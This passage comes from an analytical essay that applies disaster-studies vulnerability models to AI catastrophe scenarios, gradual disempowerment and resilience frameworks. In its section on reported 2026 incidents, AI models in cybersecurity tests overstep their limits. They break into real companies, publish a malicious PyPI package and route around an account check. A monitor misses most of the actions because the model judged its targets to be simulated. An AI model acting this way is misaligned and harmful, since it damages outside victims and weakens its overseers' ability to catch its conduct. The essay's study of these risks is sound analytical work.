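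She uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, and concentrates on three subsystems. In the economy, AI replaces routine office work, and the gains go disproportionately to those with the resources to adapt. In politics, governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. This cycle weakens democratic institutions. In the military, uses of AI affect the balance of power and the direction of further research.

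Kasirzadeh sets the scenario in 2040 and calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into a US-led bloc and one centred on China. Fabricated material has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Household devices are easy to hack, and networks of hijacked devices attack infrastructure.

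An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse and riots follow. People no longer trust one another or their institutions enough to restore order, AI systems in healthcare and communications fail, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh's scenario is close to Liu and colleagues' case of an ordinary hazard meeting an existential vulnerability, but it adds a sequence of steps that their paper lacked. These steps can be compared with the pressure and release model, which traces a disaster back from unsafe conditions to root causes. Kasirzadeh does not use that model, so the sorting of her steps below is an interpretation.

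| Stage in the model | Counterpart in the 2040 scenario |
|---|---|
| Root causes | A few companies hold most AI capability, and business resists taxation; rival blocs compete for power |
| Dynamic pressures | Rapid, unmanaged adoption of AI; mass job losses; spreading surveillance |
| Unsafe conditions | Insecure devices and power grids; unstable automated markets; a distrustful public |
| Hazard | A cyberattack on power grids across three continents |

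Root causes are the least developed part of Kasirzadeh's account. Kasirzadeh treats AI systems as the source of the first disturbance, whereas Wisner and colleagues would ask who controlled those systems and how they got that power. AI is also on both sides of the nutcracker in Wisner and colleagues' model, since it both weakens society and drives the attack. Malm's objection about global warming applies here too. The model ends when the hazard strikes, but much of the damage in the 2040 scenario comes afterwards, as one failure sets off the next.

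The size of the trigger is another difficulty. In Kasirzadeh's theory, "a modest perturbation" is enough to start the collapse, but the scenario uses a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which might do terrible damage to a healthy society as well. To show that the accumulated weakness made the difference, Kasirzadeh would need to compare the effects of the same attack on societies with and without that weakness. Watts could make this kind of comparison because rich and poor households went through the same drought.

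### Losing influence without a trigger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Krueger and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that needs no triggering event. The paper starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because they can't run without people. Consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of US economic output, and around 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits the damage it can do.

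If AI takes over these roles, that dependence disappears. The nearest existing parallel is the "rentier state", which lives on income such as oil revenue and has less reason to listen to its citizens. This change can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its users want. A firm that keeps close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and states face the same pressure from rivals. Protecting people in one area can also weaken them in another. For example, if governments support workers whom AI has replaced, those workers come to rely on a state that no longer needs them.

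At first, people might live comfortably but make fewer and fewer decisions. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. They would count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in itself.

A model built on hazard and vulnerability fits this case poorly. Both R = H × V and Liu and colleagues' formula require a hazard, and there is no obvious one here. The replacement of people by AI could count as the hazard, since a hazard may be a process, but the same process makes people vulnerable. H and V then no longer vary separately, and splitting the risk between them explains very little. The model also fits poorly because vulnerability normally leads to harm when something else happens, while here the loss of influence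 is already the harm.

The formula would be more useful at a later stage, because people who own little and whom no government needs would be badly placed in a war or a food shortage, which are hazards in the ordinary sense. Other parts of *At Risk* carry over more easily, especially the access model, which tracks the income, legal rights and social networks available to people. Kulveit and colleagues describe people losing access to all of these. But the poor in *At Risk* lose out to other people, while in this scenario humanity as a whole may lose out to systems that nobody controls.

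### Borrowed or reached independently?

None of these accounts takes its theory from disaster studies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whose article has no bibliography, call for help from social scientists and historians, who study how wars or segregation can come about without anyone intending them. Kilian relies on complexity research and ecological work on resilience, and does not cite Hewitt, Wisner or the 2018 paper. Kulveit and colleagues review related work in philosophy, economics, history, sociology and AI research, but not disaster studies. They cite Bostrom's description of a slow "whimper" and Dafoe's earlier work on how economic and military competition limits what societies can choose.

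Kasirzadeh comes closest to borrowing from disaster studies. She cites the United Nations disaster office's 2009 terminology, but only for the idea of risk as probability multiplied by consequence, which does not treat vulnerability as a separate factor. Her main sources are systems theorists such as Ludwig von Bertalanffy and Donella Meadows, along with research on failing power grids and climate tipping points. She does not cite Liu and colleagues' 2018 paper, but she has indirect links to it, since she thanks Maas for comments and cites *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, which cites it. The paper may have influenced her, but she could have taken the idea of declining resilience from systems research alone.

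*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) uses three past technological disasters to argue that AI developers may drift towards failure without negligence or malice, even while they complete every safety procedure. The argument borrows from the study of organisations that fail, whereas *At Risk* leaves out technological failures.

### From a possible path to a likely one

A scenario can be coherent and still be improbable. Kasirzadeh's figures for 2040 are part of a thought experiment, and she defends her hypothesis by saying there is "no inherent reason" to find it less plausible than the decisive one, which would leave both equally uncertain. She recommends computer simulations as the next step. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't estimate it themselves. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50 per cent chance, on top of other dangers,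 that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is his personal judgement, and the quoted passage contains no calculation.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives Covid-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon became global. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but societies survived it, so it does little to show that the damage would be irreversible.

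Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that neither scenario is likely to unfold as described. He objects that in both, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and writers in the creative industries have already gone on strike over AI. He also expects differences between American, European and Chinese institutions to produce several futures, rather than the global loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues foresee.

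He somewhat overstates how passive people are in these scenarios. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, citizens resist surveillance and riot after the blackouts, but their resistance adds to the crisis. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They think companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion, and that AI could help states suppress unrest before it had any effect.

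Whether resistance succeeds therefore depends heavily on when it happens. Jedlička allows that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people have influence largely because firms and states need them, such a late revolt would be much less likely to succeed than a strike today.

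## How far could a less vulnerable society limit the harm from advanced AI?

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also uses the equation that Liu and colleagues adapted from disaster studies, in which risk is the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. It presents the equation to machine-learning researchers as part of general risk analysis, without the social theory that accompanies it in *At Risk*. In the paper's example, the owner of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from any town, or reduce vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

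When they apply the equation to AI, they leave out the workers and match each term with a branch of safety research. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems safer goals, lowers the hazard, and monitoring lowers exposure. Robustness research lowers vulnerability by helping an AI system withstand attacks and unfamiliar situations, so the vulnerable party is mainly the AI system itself. Society is covered by a fourth branch, "systemic safety", which deals with problems such as malicious use and poor public reasoning and is supposed to lower all three terms.

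Hendrycks and Mazeika also give an extended version:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability / Ability to Cope

If people lose control of a powerful AI system, they write, the ability to cope "may be zero", which would make the risk infinite. Dividing by zero expresses alarm more than it measures risk. Halving the hazard would still leave the result infinite, so the formula cannot compare remedies in the case that worries them most. Wisner and colleagues also treat the capacity to cope as part of vulnerability, so dividing by it counts it twice unless the analyst defines vulnerability more narrowly. The terms are also not independent. Most earthquakes leave a country with some of its hospitals and savings, but losing control of the AI would itself take away the ability to cope.

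### The 2026 incidents, term by term

A real case shows how the terms apply to less extreme hazards. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that four of its models had broken into outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The details come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July 2026, and from its longer alignment assessment, published that September.

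In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional company's machines. Its instructions stated it had no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the company was real. The fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has studied less closely.

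| Term | In the incidents | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Models that acted recklessly and explained away signs that their targets were real | Better training, including tasks that reward a model for accepting failure |
| Exposure | An open internet connection | Isolation that testers verify beforehand; live monitors that can end a test |
| Vulnerability | Weak passwords and unprotected access points; a security firm's scanner that trusted PyPI packages | Ordinary security practice |
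| Ability to cope | Two victims had noticed nothing; PyPI's own systems removed the package | Faster detection and removal |

The case fits the multiplicative form well, since removing one factor would have been enough to prevent the incidents. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Its view of the hazard still changed. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model kept taking offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Isolating the tests would have hidden this problem and left it unfixed.

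Newer models did better in a simulated version of the test. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action roughly 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model that says the test is a simulation is correct.

On the victims' side, the remedy has a limit with no counterpart in floods. A flood reaches the houses on its plain, but the research model searched for a way in. Suppose that each target is open to attack with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that a search of n targets finds at least one opening is

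1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If there are 9,000 targets and one system in a thousand is open (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance that at least one is open is above 99.9 per cent. Halving the share of open systems lowers that chance only to about 99 per cent, and it stays above one half until fewer than about one system in 13,000 is open. The same improvement in security would still halve the number of systems that the search could break into, which matters a good deal when harm grows with the number of victims, but much less when a single breach is enough to cause the harm.

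### Measuring countries and companies

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, try to measure how well a society could withstand AI-related harm. They borrow from disaster research, taking their definition of vulnerability from the United Nations disaster office and their other categories from work on resilience. Their indicators fall into three groups. Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poverty, weak public services or heavy reliance on digital systems. Coping capacity covers the resources that let it absorb a shock and recover soon afterwards, such as emergency services and medical stockpiles. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term planning and adjustment, such as training security specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

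These groups were difficult to keep apart. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, makes a country more vulnerable to an epidemic and also reduces its capacity to cope with one. The framework's designers considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would follow if society did not respond at all. That would have removed the overlap, but they saw no practical way to measure that harm.

They applied the framework to two dangers in Australia, AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks. Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 30 per cent of its businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyberattack, against an OECD average of about 20 per cent. Australia ranked in the top tier of one international cybersecurity index, yet only 15 per cent of government bodies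 met the required security practices in 2024.

Gandhi and colleagues ran this exploratory trial to learn about the practical difficulties and did not attempt an overall score. The main difficulty was that they had no baseline for interpreting the results, since they had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor collected the same data for other countries. The trial did produce a usable list of weaknesses, including medical stockpiles and the missing DNA screening, but such a list does not show how much harm fixing them would prevent.

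The evidence on natural hazards was stronger because researchers could test their indicators against two decades of recorded deaths. Gandhi and colleagues have no comparable record for AI, and the indicators used for natural hazards may not apply to it. Richer countries tend to have fewer deaths in storms and earthquakes, but they also tend to depend more on digital services. In Australia, where internet penetration is 97 per cent, a faulty update from one American security firm cost the country more than a billion Australian dollars in July 2024.

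Another problem is that AI models can be used across national borders. Under the framework, developers could give some offensive cyber capabilities a lower priority where a country is resilient to cyberattacks, but somebody in that country could use the same model against a fragile one. The framework also leaves out loss of control over AI, on the grounds that the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity to deal with it "remain underdeveloped". It therefore doesn't cover the danger that Hendrycks and Mazeika feared would leave no ability to cope.

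Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, use the framework to assess how a company makes society more or less resilient. They focus on AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks, and define 16 indicators. The vulnerability indicators include how widely a company deploys its agents and how much it lets them do without approval. The coping indicators include the means to halt an agent and repair the damage, and the adaptive indicators include outside testing and public reporting of incidents.

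Simons and colleagues searched 21 public Microsoft documents for evidence on each indicator. Coverage was strongest where resilience suited the company's product strategy, as with security products and controls on agents' identities. It was weaker where a commitment would conflict with commercial interests, as with fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, duties to shut systems down and compensation for people harmed. Public documents cannot show what a company does in private, and results from one company cannot be generalized to the industry. Still, this version is closer to *At Risk* than the national version is, because Simons and colleagues ask who produces the vulnerability and what those producers gain by it.

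### Expert ratings and untested remedies

Without a record of past harm, researchers can ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, using a Delphi study. In this kind of survey, experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The panel had 272 members from 37 countries, and 214 members completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and for most questions members rated only the risks they knew well.

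The study defined vulnerability as exposure (how far an actor depends on or deals with AI) plus sensitivity (how badly a given hazard would hurt it). This definition omits the ability to recover, which is central to the one in *At Risk*. Experts rated AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees subject to AI decisions, as the most vulnerable, with a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for both groups on almost every risk. They rated suppliers of computing power and data as the least vulnerable. They assigned responsibility mainly to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and gave affected stakeholders a responsibility rating of only 2 or 3.

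This separation between those who bear the harm and those who could prevent it resembles the example in *At Risk* of a tenant on an unstable slope who has no say over land ownership. But it partly follows from the categories, since a group called "affected stakeholders" is likely to score highly for being affected. Because the categories are also roles in the AI industry and its market, they cannot show whether poor users are more vulnerable than rich ones, which was the main question in the older theory.

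The panel also estimated the chance of catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or comparable damage to institutions. With no new safeguards, its average estimate was 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic" safeguards, only five risks remained above 10 per cent, though none fell below 5 per cent. These are expert judgements, and Saeri and colleagues note that their panel members are specialists in AI risk with no proven record as forecasters, and that such specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The difference between the two scenarios also cannot show what resilience would achieve, because the study described the safeguards only briefly and different experts may have imagined different ones.

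Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) review the remedies in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which over 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide. They define societal resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. An organisation might resist cyberattacks by requiring a second proof of identity at login, absorb them by isolating infected machines, recover by restoring offline backups, and adapt by reporting what happened so that others can learn.

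Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to make society less vulnerable to AI "uneven and largely untested". Most of their examples come from dangers that did not involve AI, and they found little evidence of how well the measures work against dangers that do. A measure can also fail because of a weakness somewhere else. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but damaged roads and railways kept their staff from getting to work. AI can help defenders find flaws in software before anyone exploits them, but the same tools help attackers, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side benefits more.

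Money is another constraint, because the benefits of resilience are spread across society and no single firm has much reason to pay for them. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems total up to £4 million, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. But research interest is growing. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *International Scientific Priorities for Building a Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem* (2026) devotes one of its four main chapters to societal resilience, alongside chapters on risk assessment, system development and control.

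### If no defence would be enough

Resilience measures depend on somebody still being able to respond. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they call for an international halt to its development. If they are right, stockpiles and backups would not change the outcome. Liu and colleagues had already conceded that vulnerability hardly matters for some extreme hazards, though their examples came from physics.

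A superintelligent system could also adapt to the defences it met, whereas an earthquake does not seek out the buildings that inspectors missed. The 2026 incidents showed a weak form of this behaviour. When Mythos 5 could not get the phone number it needed to register an email account, it found a provider that did not require one. Anthropic later ran one of its monitoring systems over the transcript. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task, and its newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The incidents therefore show that a hazard of this kind can weaken a defence without trying to, but they do not show that defence is hopeless.

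The comparison with natural hazards fails most clearly on prevention. Nobody can prevent an earthquake, so reducing vulnerability is often the best a society can do, but a superintelligence will exist only if people build it. Spending on resilience could even make matters worse if developers treated it as permission to release more dangerous systems. Giving cyber risks a lower priority in resilient countries might encourage developers in the same way.

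For dangers that allow no recovery, Hendrycks and Mazeika measure prevention in "nines of reliability". If p is the probability of avoiding failure, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 99 per cent gives two nines and 99.9 per cent gives three. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. In an ordinary industry there comes a point where the remaining risk is acceptable, but they argue that existential risks have no such point, because a society cannot survive even one failure. This is a good argument for putting prevention first. It does not show that prevention will succeed, and Gandhi and colleagues cite researchers who expect restrictions on AI systems to work less well as falling training costs let more people build powerful ones. Against a superintelligence, though, cheaper training would make prevention harder without making resilience any more effective.

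One reply is to accept that the hazard could be overwhelming and ask why anyone would build it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already pointed to competitive pressure as a cause of unsafe engineering. Saeri and colleagues describe this pressure as a collective action problem, in which a developer that slows down bears the losses alone while everyone shares the benefit. Their panel ranked competition among the five most severe risks and estimated the chance that it would lead to catastrophe at about 17 per cent without new safeguards and 7 per cent with them.

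We can read the 2026 incidents in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by that spring the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10 per cent as faulty. It suspects that faults of this kind, which can teach a model to cheat, contributed to the incidents. In the pressure and release model, this haste was a dynamic pressure. Anthropic does not say that competition caused it, but wants an industry-wide agreement on the pace of development to guard against a race to the bottom.

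Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this. They propose an international halt, which is itself a change in institutions and incentives, because they do not expect developers to stop on their own. They can agree with the structural writers that society has to change and still disagree with them about whether it could survive a superintelligence if that change failed.

Another reply is that much of the harm from AI will fall far short of extinction. The systems that broke into companies in 2026 used basic techniques, and better passwords would have stopped some of the intrusions. PyPI's automatic removal of the malicious package limited its spread. Measures like these are worth having whatever one thinks of superintelligence, and they may also delay a dangerous system that is not yet powerful enough to bypass them. It is unknown how long that would remain true as systems improve.

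The reply about lesser harms supports the vulnerability paradigm in its original sense. If two organisations face the same AI system and only one has weak passwords, vulnerability explains the difference in their losses, as it did for rich and poor households in Watts's drought. The reply about competition changes the paradigm's meaning. In *At Risk*, root causes lead to unsafe conditions for the people whom a hazard will strike. In this reply they lead to the hazard itself, which puts them on the hazard side of the nutcracker, where Malm placed the oil industry. The reply shows that society would be responsible for a catastrophe caused by superintelligence, but not that the victims' vulnerability would explain it. A government that accepted the reply would concentrate on developers' incentives, and it could succeed without making any potential victim less vulnerable.
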